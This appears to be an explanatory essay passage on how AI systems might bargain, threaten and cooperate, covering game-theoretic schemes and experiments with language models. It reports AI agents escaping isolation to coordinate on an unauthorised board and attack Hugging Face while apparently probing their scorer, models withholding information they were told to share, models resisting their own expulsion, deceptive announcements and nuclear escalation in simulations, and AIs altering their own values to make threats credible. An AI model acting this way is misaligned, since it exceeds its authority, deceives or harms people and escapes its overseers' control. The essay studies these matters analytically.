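Two AIs could avoid making incompatible commitments by putting off all commitments until they had met and talked. But an AI that is known to wait is easy to exploit, because a rival that commits in the meantime can expect it to give way. The two could instead agree that no commitment takes effect until a week after it is announced, so that either could withdraw if their commitments clashed. Each would then have a reason to hold out until the last minute, hoping that the other would withdraw first. The agreement also wouldn't cover commitments already made in secret.

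Another idea is to make a conditional commitment, such as demanding 60 per cent unless the other side has made an incompatible demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this always works. An AI may prefer a commitment with no exceptions because it reasons that a rival who expects it to back down will demand more.

A subtler policy is to refuse greedy demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose that war is worth nothing to either side and that North's AI considers an equal split of 100 units fair. If South's AI demands 60, North's AI agrees 80 per cent of the time and otherwise fights. South then expects 0.8 × 60 = 48 units, less than the 50 it could have had by asking for half. If South's AI demands 80, North's AI agrees only 60 per cent of the time, and South again expects 48. Small disagreements about what is fair carry little risk of war, because if South's AI sincerely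 thinks it deserves 52, North's AI can agree 95 per cent of the time and still leave South with slightly less than 50 on average.

This policy seems the best reply, because it doesn't reward whoever commits first or turn every quarrel into a war. But it deters South's AI only if South's AI knows about it before committing. If South's AI has already committed to demanding 80 because it expected North to surrender, the policy leads to war 40 per cent of the time. North's AI would then average 12 units, compared with 20 if it gave in. The policy also needs a figure for the fair share, and South's AI may not accept that figure.

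### Rival ideas of a fair share

Suppose North's AI gets a utility of 1 from each of the field's 100 units and South's AI gets 0.5, perhaps because South's refineries are less efficient. Both get nothing if they fail to agree. Economists have proposed several rules for dividing the gains.

| Rule | Units for North | Units for South |
|---|---|---|
| Nash: largest product of the two gains | 50 | 50 |
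| Equal gains | 33 | 67 |
| Largest total gain | 100 | 0 |

If North gets *x* units, its gain is *x* and South's is 0.5(100 − *x*). The rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash maximizes the product of the gains, *x* × 0.5(100 − *x*), which gives North 50 units. Equal gains require *x* = 0.5(100 − *x*), which gives North about 33 units and South about 67. If North's AI commits to Nash's rule and South's AI commits to equal gains, they demand a total of about 117 units from a field that holds 100.

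Both AIs could defend their rules honestly. South's AI could ask why North should gain twice as much from the deal. North's AI could answer that nobody can compare their utilities, and that Nash's rule gives the same split even if someone doubles South's utilities. Under equal gains, that doubling would cut South's share from 67 units to 50, so South's AI would have a reason to pretend South gets little from each unit.

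In Kokotajlo's story, the AIs disagree over Nash's rule and one by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. The rules agree in the example above, but differ if both AIs get 1 from each unit and South has no use for more than 50. Nash's rule still splits the field equally. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives North 67 units and South 33, because each then gets two-thirds of its best result (100 for North and 50 for South). If each AI insists on the rule that favours it, together they again demand 117 units.

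*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares these four rules on five attractive properties. All four rules are efficient and impartial, but none has all of the other three properties. For example, Nash's rule can leave a party worse off when there is more to share, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can change its answer when someone removes an option that nobody was going to choose. A more intelligent AI would understand these trade-offs better, but that understanding wouldn't settle which property to give up.

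The problem is much smaller in symmetrical disputes, though disputes between real powers are seldom symmetrical. If the parties could swap places without changing anything, every impartial rule treats them alike, by an equal split or a fair coin toss.

### Agents trained on different rules

Stastny and colleagues also tested how AI agents cope with such disagreements. They trained pairs of agents together in four games, then had each agent play with agents from other pairs. Two of the games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate, while the other two have several.

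In the simpler of these, both players have to choose the same option. The first option gives them payoffs of 4 and 1, the second gives them 2 each, and a mismatch gives them nothing. The first has the larger total and the second is more equal. Under Nash's rule, they would toss a coin between the two, for average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. The more complicated game is a version of the Coin Game in which the players can collect some coins only by moving onto them together. Always taking these coins gives the largest total, but one player benefits more. For a fairer result, that player must sometimes let the other take a coin alone.

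The experiments used two learning methods known to produce cooperation. One takes into account how an agent's behaviour will affect what its partner learns. The other trains an agent to maximise some measure of joint welfare and to punish a partner that defects. In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents that had never met usually cooperated. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse with strangers that followed the same rule, and much worse with strangers that followed a different one. In the modified Coin Game, some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

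The researchers then built agents that accepted more than one rule. Such an agent switches to another rule on its list if its partner seems to be following a different one, and punishes only real defection. In the simple matching game, these agents failed only when their lists had no rule in common.

Scores in the modified Coin Game ran from 0 for failure to 1 for the best result under any of the rules tested. When one agent would only maximise the total and its partner insisted on equality, the pair scored 0.12. The total-maximising agent scored 0.82 with a partner like itself and 0.69 with a flexible partner. When the mismatched agents swapped roles in the game, however, they scored at least 0.85.

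A stubborn partner can exploit a flexible agent. An agent that accepts either rule ends up following whichever one its partner insists on, so each developer has a reason to build one that accepts only a few rules. Stastny and colleagues prove that, past a certain point, an agent can't get better at cooperating with agents that follow other rules without becoming exploitable, even if the agents can talk.

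The agents were small networks that had exact information about each other's payoffs but couldn't discuss what was fair. Today's language models can at least discuss fairness, so they might avoid many of the failures in these games. The trade-off would remain, because a model that is easily persuaded to accept another idea of fairness is also easy to exploit.

### Threats

Besides fighting for a share of the field, an AI might threaten to destroy something it has no use for, just because the other side values it. Suppose South's AI demands 30 units and threatens to wreck North's power stations if it doesn't get them. The attack would lose North power worth 50 units, and South would lose 5. If North's AI believes the threat, it loses less by giving in.

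Threats are attractive because a threat that works never has to be carried out. South's AI gains 30 if North's AI gives in and loses 5 if it has to attack, so it gains on average if North's AI gives in more than one time in seven. But once North's AI has refused, South's AI has no reason to attack, because it would lose 5 and gain nothing. It therefore has to bind itself in advance to attack if refused, which powerful AIs may be much better at than people.

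North's AI could adopt a policy of never giving in. If South's AI is sure of this, it has no reason to make the threat. But if South's AI thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that North's AI is bluffing, the threat has an expected value of 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5 = 2, so it makes the threat. North's AI was not bluffing and refuses, and South's AI destroys the power stations. A firm policy that the other side doesn't fully believe can therefore leave North worse off than a reputation for weakness would. The two AIs may also disagree about what counts as a threat. South's AI might see its demand as an ordinary claim for compensation for past pollution and expect North's AI to treat it that way.

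Threats could cause worse losses than ordinary wars. In a war, South's AI attacks the targets that help it win, and much of the harm to North's people is a side effect. When South's AI makes a threat, it looks for the harm that North's AI most wants to avoid. It also has reason to threaten far more harm than its demand is worth, because a larger threat is more likely to work. If North's AI cares about people, they are the obvious target, whereas an AI that wanted only paperclips would attract threats against paperclips. Kokotajlo remarks that if an AI with good values ended up in many such fights, we would wish we had built a paperclip maximiser instead.

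### Changing one's aims to bargain better

Instead of making a promise, North's AI could change what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI might alter its utility function to become better at cooperating, promising, threatening and resisting blackmail. For example, North's AI could make itself dislike rewarding threats so much that giving in would count as an extra loss of 25. It would then lose 55 by giving in and only 50 by refusing, so it would refuse even without a promise.

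This works only if other AIs can see at least part of the AI's utility function and respond to it. The same method would also work for an attacker, which could change its own utility function to favor carrying out threats.

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final aim. The strong version of the thesis would fail if intelligent AIs had reason to change their aims to influence others. Miller and his co-authors suggest that AIs in very competitive surroundings might even adopt nearly the same utility function because of its effect on others.

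The argument is purely theoretical. An AI that judges a change to its aims by its present aims will make the change only if it gains more in bargaining than it loses by having a successor that wants something slightly different. If a treaty or trusted hardware would make its refusal equally believable, it would do better to keep its aims. But if changing its aims is easier than proving it will keep a promise, an AI that began by serving its people could end up caring more about punishing their enemies.

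### Safe Pareto improvements

Because agreeing on a fair division may be hard, some researchers look for ways to make disagreement less harmful. One fallback is the lottery that could settle who gets an indivisible mine, with odds that match each side's chance of winning a war. In the original seabed dispute, the AIs could agree to hold a lottery for the field, at odds of 60 to 40, if their talks fail. This would avoid losing 25 units to war. The AIs wouldn't have to agree on a fair split, and each could still demand as much in the talks as it would have otherwise.

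Similarly, people have sometimes let a duel between two champions replace a battle. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that AIs simulate a war when their odds of winning are harder to work out. In either case, the AIs still have to bind the loser to the result.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a general theory of such arrangements. In its main example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If both raise armies, the payoffs are those in the Chicken table above. If only one does, it invades and gets 5, and the other gets −5. Both therefore raise armies, and they may end up at war. If neither had an army, conflicting demands would be harmless, and each country would get 1.

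Neither country knows how the representatives will play Chicken. So the countries jointly instruct them not to raise armies, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The representatives now face the same payoffs as before and should make the same choices, so they still hold back if they would have done so before. If they would have gone to war, they send two leaders to claim the desert, and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

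A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties interact that leaves each at least as well off however the original interaction would have gone. If *G* is the original game, *G′* the new one and Π the outcome the representatives reach, the formal condition is:

*uᵢ*(Π(*G′*)) ≥ *uᵢ*(Π(*G*)) for every party *i*, with certainty

Here *uᵢ* is the party's original utility, not the one it gave its representative. A change that helps on average but sometimes leaves a party worse off doesn't qualify, so the parties can accept the new game without estimating how likely a war was.

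To prove that the desert plan meets this condition, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the rival does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way, even if the options have different names. Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other country giving the same one, as in a program equilibrium, because a country that disarmed alone would be invaded.

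Safety limits what these improvements can do. If one country would have taken the whole desert while the other held back, the result stays 2 and 0, because helping the loser would leave the winner worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a game in which steady cooperation would give both players more on average than they get now, but no safe change can achieve this, because a player who would have won outright would get less.

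The parties may not always need to read each other's instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe improvements based on promises whose breach the other side could detect afterwards, such as disarmament, a promise not to use certain options. This would suit AIs that can't understand each other's code but can see each other's fleets. However, detecting a breach afterwards is little use to a state that the breach has destroyed.

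### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that an AI adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of the things the AI or its principal already values. Suppose North's AI comes to care slightly more about a worthless buoy than about the power stations. South's AI can now threaten the buoy and expect the same concessions as if it had threatened the power stations. If North's AI refuses and South's AI sinks the buoy, North's people lose nothing that matters to them.

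Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Oesterheld and credits Baumann with naming it in a 2017 blog post.

South's AI will switch targets only if it gains from the switch. Suppose North's AI gives in to either threat half the time. A threat against the power stations is then worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 units to South. If South loses only 4 units by sinking the buoy, a threat against the buoy is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 4 = 13. The switch also reduces North's average loss from 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 40 units to 0.5 × 30 = 15.

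The switch fails if South's AI suspects that North's AI doesn't care about the buoy. North's AI must therefore actually change its aims, or commit to responding to threats against the buoy as it would to threats against the power stations. Giving in less often over the buoy would lead South's AI to threaten the stations again, while giving in more often would only make North's AI easier to exploit.

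### Renegotiation

Even if a safe improvement would help both AIs, each might refuse it in case accepting weakens its bargaining position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when AIs would choose such an improvement for selfish reasons. It assumes that each AI submits the program it expects to do best, based on beliefs about its rival that may be wrong.

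In one example, two AI assistants choose a time for their principals to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and neither principal gets anything. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite slot because it believes the other will probably give way. If both insist, the principals get nothing, even though the assistants can read each other's code.

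DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second step. Each program keeps its original demand but also proposes what to do if the demands clash, such as meeting in the third slot. If both programs make the same proposal, they carry it out. Otherwise, each does what it would have done without the second step. Adding the step therefore can't hurt an AI unless its rival punishes it for being willing to renegotiate, and the researchers assume that no AI expects such punishment.

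Two AIs might still want different proposals, which would recreate the original conflict. A partial solution is a fallback that gives each party the least it could get from any efficient outcome, which is 1 each in the scheduling example. The researchers prove that, under similar assumptions, neither AI has a reason to refuse this fallback. A rival gains nothing by being more aggressive, because the fallback gives it no more than it could have had by giving in completely.

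In the Chicken table, the fallback would give each AI at least 0 when their demands clash, instead of −3. This protects AIs from catastrophic wars but does little about milder ones. In the original seabed dispute, North's AI expected 50 units from a war and nothing from surrendering the field, so guaranteeing it at least what it would get by surrendering would not help it. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that AIs with unlucky beliefs can do no better than the fallback.

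The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example where the guarantee would matter, in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If both are willing to renegotiate, they keep their demands but agree that if talks fail, they will have an ordinary struggle for power, without the device.

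### Whether cheaper conflict invites bolder demands

The main objection to all these schemes is that, like insurance, they encourage risk-taking. If failed talks lead to a lottery instead of a war, an AI has less to fear from demanding too much.

Chicken shows how serious this could be. Suppose a ban on the worst weapons raises the payoff of war from −3 to −1. In the equilibrium where both AIs choose at random, each now demands the field half the time instead of a quarter of the time. They fight one time in four instead of one in 16, so making war less terrible lowers each AI's average payoff from 0.75 to 0.5. If they had kept demanding the field only a quarter of the time, the ban would have raised their average payoff to 0.875.

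Surrogate goals have the same weakness. If North's AI gives in to only 10 per cent of threats, South's AI would lose 1.5 units on average by threatening the power stations, so it makes no threat. But if South loses only 1 unit by sinking the buoy, it gains 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 1 = 2.1 units on average by threatening to sink it. South's AI therefore makes a threat that it wouldn't have made without the surrogate goal, and North loses 3 units on average.

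A well-designed scheme has to leave the incentive to demand unchanged. North's AI could protect the buoy so well that sinking it would be almost as hard for South as attacking the power stations. In the desert example, the representatives have to treat a harmless clash as if it were a war. But each country would like to cheat. If one country secretly told its representative that a clash was worth 1, that representative would always demand the desert. The other side's representative, still treating a clash as −3, would give way if it expected this.

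The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks an AI should accept a safe improvement only if it doesn't lead the other side to demand more. It considers two tests. The first requires South's AI to demand the same amount whether or not North's AI takes part. The second requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that North's AI wouldn't take part. Suppose South's AI demands 60 per cent in either case, but would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known there would be no lottery to fall back on. It would pass the first test but fail the second. The Center hasn't settled which test AIs should use.

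Both tests depend on what an AI would have done in circumstances that never arose, which may be very hard to check. The second is especially demanding, because a government that expects to use surrogate goals in 20 years may already be training its AIs and building its fleets differently. So safe improvements are still possible despite the objection, but only for AIs that can prove a lot about how they reached their demands.

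The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe improvements even if nobody prepares for them now, though it isn't confident. It worries that people or early AIs will rule them out by accident. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test current models for signs of this, such as recommending an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives. Sensible precautions could also rule out safe improvements. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal.

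## How present AI systems treat one another

Researchers can put existing language models into disputes somewhat like the imaginary one between North's AI and South's AI, and count how often they cooperate. Most of these experiments give several copies of one model different roles, such as five fishermen on the same lake. Very few involve models with different values, which is the case many-to-many alignment is about.

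### Fishing a shared lake

Several of the experiments build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents, all running on the same model, fish a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the agents catch 10 tons each from a full lake, 50 tons remain and the lake fills up again. If they catch 14 tons each, 30 tons remain, so the next month starts with 60. Once the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, but the agents graze sheep on a shared pasture or run factories that pollute a river.

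The researchers tested 15 models, with five runs of each version, and counted a run as a success if the resource lasted 12 months. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 runs out of 15, and most models never succeeded. Groups lasted longer when the researchers prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Talking to one another also cut the agents' overuse by 21 per cent.

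All the agents in these runs had the same instructions and, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out, the same role and the same right to take fish. In a further experiment, Piatti and colleagues had four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit and not care about the others. These groups succeeded in 5 runs out of 15 instead of 8. A difference of three runs could be luck, but the catches also became much less equal. In one successful run, the newcomer took a great deal at first and less after the others argued with it.

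Models have improved a lot since then. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer ones in the lake game, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs per model in each condition. Each agent now needed 7 units of fish a round and left the game permanently if its catch and savings didn't cover this. Agents could also write laws as short computer programs that capped catches, moved savings around or expelled a member. A law that won a majority ran automatically in every later round, so these agents had a reliable way to bind themselves, which North's AI and South's AI lacked.

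When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 30 of 40 runs, compared with 21 for groups that could only talk. The difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it yields 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. Rehm didn't count an expelled agent as starving, so a group could succeed by expelling a member in time. Groups with laws managed this in one of 40 runs, and groups without laws never succeeded.

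Across all versions of the lake, 17 per cent of the laws the agents proposed would have expelled a member named in the law's preview, but only 1.6 per cent of those passed. Agents sometimes wrote an expulsion rule in general terms and learned only from the preview whom it would remove. Seven of the eight models then supported their own proposal less often if it would remove them than if it would remove another agent. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposal 85 per cent of the time when it would expel another agent and 3 per cent of the time when it would expel Qwen itself. These agents shared a model and a set of instructions, but each had its own survival at stake, like copies of an AI competing for scarce electricity.

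Rehm found two changes that helped. When the models could reason at length before proposing laws and voting, the groups succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, every time by reducing their numbers. Giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start also led to 11 successes. In ten of those, all five agents survived because they voted to share out the money. The treasury worked much like the side payments that could settle the dispute over a single mine.

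### Reasoning and free-riding

While longer reasoning helped Rehm's groups, an earlier experiment seemed to show that it makes models selfish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among everyone sharing it, whatever each had put in. If all seven share one pot, the game is a seven-player Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes, so it earns more by keeping its tokens, but if everybody contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. The agents could also choose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another and a group without that power.

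The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave the most, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in the study the researchers based their game on. The reasoning models, all from OpenAI, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. One of them, o1-mini, gave 5 tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time.

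The prompts gave the agents the rules and the history of play but no aim, such as earning tokens or helping the group, so an agent that gave nothing wasn't disobeying instructions. The agents also couldn't talk to each other, and the researchers shuffled their names every round, so no agent could earn a reputation. North's AI and South's AI would be able to talk to each other and earn reputations.

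The conclusion that reasoning corrupts cooperation seems too strong. Most models had five runs, but two of the five reasoning setups had only one. When the researchers raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Its average earnings still fell, perhaps because the agents' ratio of punishments to rewards rose.

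### Withholding help that costs nothing

In the public-goods game, an agent has a selfish reason to hold back. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies a game without that reason. Ten copies of a model play 20 rounds, and each starts with some of 100 pieces of information. An agent earns revenue by completing tasks that each need four pieces, most of which other agents hold. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, and it keeps its own copy. The instructions tell all ten to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue. Like the delivery firm's drones, the agents have the same aim, but unlike the drones, they can communicate.

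The researchers tested eight models five times each and compared the results with those of a simple program that always requests what it needs and always answers requests. They also ran versions in which a program either sent all the requests or answered all of them, and the model did the rest. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total for five of the models.

| Model | Ordinary game | Program sends requests | Program answers requests |
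|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

When a program answered every request, o3 completed 95 per cent of the possible tasks, so it understood how to ask for and use information. But the group got almost nothing done when o3 only had to answer requests and hand in finished work. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information, even though they gained nothing by it and had been told to share.

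In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests, but its score fell from 50 to 17 per cent when a program sent the requests. A model that was simply unwilling to share would have done badly in both. Something about the automatic requests, perhaps their number, may have affected how o3-mini behaved.

In the version of the experiment closest to a market, the researchers paid the sender a small bonus for each truthful answer. The models that had withheld information then shared much more. For models that had trouble with the task itself, step-by-step instructions helped more than the bonus and roughly doubled their output.

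*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) draws on both of these experiments when it warns that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation. That seems right, and it counts against the hope that AIs will learn to cooperate just by getting smarter. But it doesn't follow that reasoning makes cooperation worse, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best, is also a reasoning model. Across the eight models, general ability had almost no relationship with the score, though eight models are too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

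### Simulated nuclear crises

In military simulations, models have often been quick to escalate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites two experiments from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts, and Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

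Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games. Every turn, both leaders simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even the minor ones, though models sometimes became less violent. After one side had taken a nuclear step, the other backed off only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the simulation's random accidents turned it into an all-out attack.

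When Claude's actions were mild, they matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its medium-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. A rival that had learned to trust its announcements over small matters was therefore poorly prepared when the stakes rose.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because they exploited its restraint. When the scenario had a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight games. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the difference.

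The roles assigned to the models gave the two leaders in each game sharply opposed aims. Payne described one leader to the models as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and in some scenarios he told the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. The rules also left little to bargain over, because any territory one side gained, the other lost, and a side won outright once it got far enough ahead. Fearon's argument for settlement depends on losses that both sides would like to avoid. Fighting wore down both armies in this game, but territory decided the winner, so there may often have been no settlement that both sides preferred to fighting.

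But the rules didn't force the models to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond threatening gestures with its nuclear forces. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats and ended after 16 turns.

### Models from different developers in one town

*Emergence World*, a simulation by the company Emergence AI, comes closer to mixing values. Ten agents live in a simulated town for up to 15 days and have to earn the energy they need to survive. They can vote on rules, and they can also commit crimes such as arson. The company ran four worlds that each used a single model and a fifth that mixed models from different developers. All five had the same roles and starting conditions.

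The worlds turned out very differently. Fortune (2026) reported that the world run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed orderly and lost none of its agents, who cast 98 per cent of their votes in favour of the proposals. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes. Those running on GPT-5-mini committed two, but their world lasted seven days. Grok 4.1 Fast's world had 183 crimes, and Gizmodo reported that all its agents were dead within four days.

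In the mixed world, the agents committed 352 crimes and rejected 37 per cent of 59 proposals, the highest share in any of the worlds. Seven of the ten agents died. These figures don't establish that models with different characters get on badly. The mixed world had fewer crimes than Gemini's and more survivors than Grok's, and its problems could have come from agents that would have caused them in any world. To find out, we would need to compare how each model behaved in the mixed world and in its own.

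Any differences between the agents in the mixed world came from their developers' training, since Emergence AI didn't assign them different values. That makes this the most realistic of the experiments in one way, but it also leaves unclear whether the models had different goals or just different levels of skill at running a town. Emergence AI ran each setup several times and found the same broad pattern, but its published figures come from one run of each.

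### Training models to negotiate

All of these experiments used models without further training. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, better at resolving disputes. They trained it by having it negotiate 1,100 invented dilemmas with a frozen copy of itself. In each, the model and its copy took opposing personas from a list of 25 pairs, such as one that minimises cost and one that maximises quality.

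In one test dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which somebody else is in prison. One persona wants to protect the client's confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. After training, the model proposed that the therapist guide the client towards voluntarily confessing to the authorities.

During training, the copies talk for up to seven turns while another model, GPT-4o-mini, checks whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. If they haven't, the trained copy gets a reward of zero. If they have, GPT-4o-mini scores the plan from 0 to 5 according to how well it promotes "collective agency", meaning a mixture of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The trained copy then becomes more likely to say the kinds of things that led to higher scores.

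During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent. The researchers then tested the model on 100 new conflicts, repeating the test three times. GPT-5.2 judged the solutions and preferred the trained model's to the original model's in 57 to 63 per cent of comparisons, depending on how the models generated their text. The researchers had also trained a copy for collective agency without any negotiating, and its solutions beat the original model's only about 40 per cent of the time. In this case, training a model to serve a goal without negotiating seems to have made it slightly worse at reconciling that goal with somebody else's.

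The personas had conflicting priorities, but both copies were instructed to pursue the same overall aim, promoting collective agency, and to take account of the other side's goal. The reward depended on the quality of the final plan, not on how much each persona got out of it, so a copy that gave in completely could still have earned a high score. The researchers warn that faster agreement may sometimes mean a premature compromise.

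It is also unknown whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar partners. The model trained against a copy of itself, and the researchers leave negotiation between different models to future work. There is some reason to doubt that the skill would carry over, because Stastny and colleagues' small networks did much worse with unfamiliar partners that followed a different rule of fairness. A partner that has learned to hold out might also exploit a model that has learned that failing to agree is the worst outcome.

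### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents cooperated on a far larger scale than in any of these experiments. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

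This suggests that capable agents can cooperate in large numbers without being told to, even when people don't want them to. It is weak evidence about how agents with differing values would behave, because these agents all came from one developer and were taking part in the same evaluation, so they had no obvious reason to compete. If we count powers by their aims, the whole group may have been a single power. No agent is known to have given up something it wanted for the sake of another's aims, or to have relied on a rival's promise.

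The incident would have been more informative if half of the agents had worked for a different company and wanted to protect Hugging Face. About 500 agents stayed out of the attack, but the counts alone don't show whether they objected to it or were busy with something else.

The incident also suggests that some findings may soon be out of date. Yadav and colleagues' copies of o3 withheld information they had been told to share, whereas later OpenAI agents shared a great deal without being asked. The two situations are too different to compare directly, but models may not keep failing at simple teamwork.

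### How far to trust these experiments

When models in an experiment have conflicting aims, the aims usually come from their prompts. The newcomer in GovSim was greedy because the researchers told it to be, and the same model would have been generous if they had asked for that. Such experiments show how well a model acts out a conflict, but not how it would handle a conflict over aims it acquired in training. To test that, researchers would need models whose training had given them different aims, and would have to verify that the aims did differ.

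The agents also had nothing real to lose. An agent that starved in Rehm's simulated lake lost nothing that the model is known to care about, and Payne's games destroyed no real cities. People sometimes behave differently when an experimenter pays them real money, and there is no obvious way to pay a language model. If AIs avoid war because it would destroy things they value, a simulation that destroys nothing leaves out their main reason to settle.

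A model may recognise that it is being tested. Public-goods games are standard in economics textbooks, which models have been trained on. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, agents whose contributions declined were much more likely than cooperative ones to cite the Nash equilibrium to justify a choice. They may have been giving what they took to be the correct answer to an exam question. METR thought that the Hugging Face agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, so those agents seem to have known that they were being graded. A model that knows this might behave differently than it would elsewhere, and possibly better.

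Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of model. Rehm asked models to vote 5,760 times on one law that would permanently remove an agent, changing only the circumstances and a short note at the end of the prompt. A single sentence could move support for the voter's own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. In another set of votes, an expulsion rule won 8 per cent support when the preview named an agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55 per cent when the same rule would take effect only in a later crisis. Telling voters exactly what the rule's code did failed to close the gap.

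Some results are less fragile. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated their game with different numbers and with a prompt written as a story, and Llama-3.3-70B still mostly cooperated while o1-mini still mostly didn't. They ran these checks on only those two models.

Groups struggle to hold back from a shared resource when it is scarce, both in GovSim and in Rehm's tests of newer models. Agents also tend to protect their own position. Seven of Rehm's eight models did so, and none of Payne's three ever offered a concession. These models come from different developers, so the results probably don't reflect one company's training methods, but they could reflect something all the models share, such as having learned from human writing about scarcity and war.

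The effect of reasoning has differed between studies. It was associated with less cooperation among OpenAI's early reasoning models, but with more successes on Rehm's lake. Models also do not seem to have a fixed degree of cooperativeness. Payne sees a resemblance between his results and those of an earlier tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, covering nearly 32,000 decisions. In that tournament, Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models cooperated even when it ruined them. But both studies were contests between rivals, and in Yadav and colleagues' game, OpenAI's o3 refused to help its own teammates.

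Claude Sonnet 4 took part in two of the experiments. It answered 88 per cent of requests for information when working with nine colleagues towards a common goal, but used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games when playing the leader of a nuclear power. Its behaviour in either experiment would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

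## What agreement among AIs would mean for people

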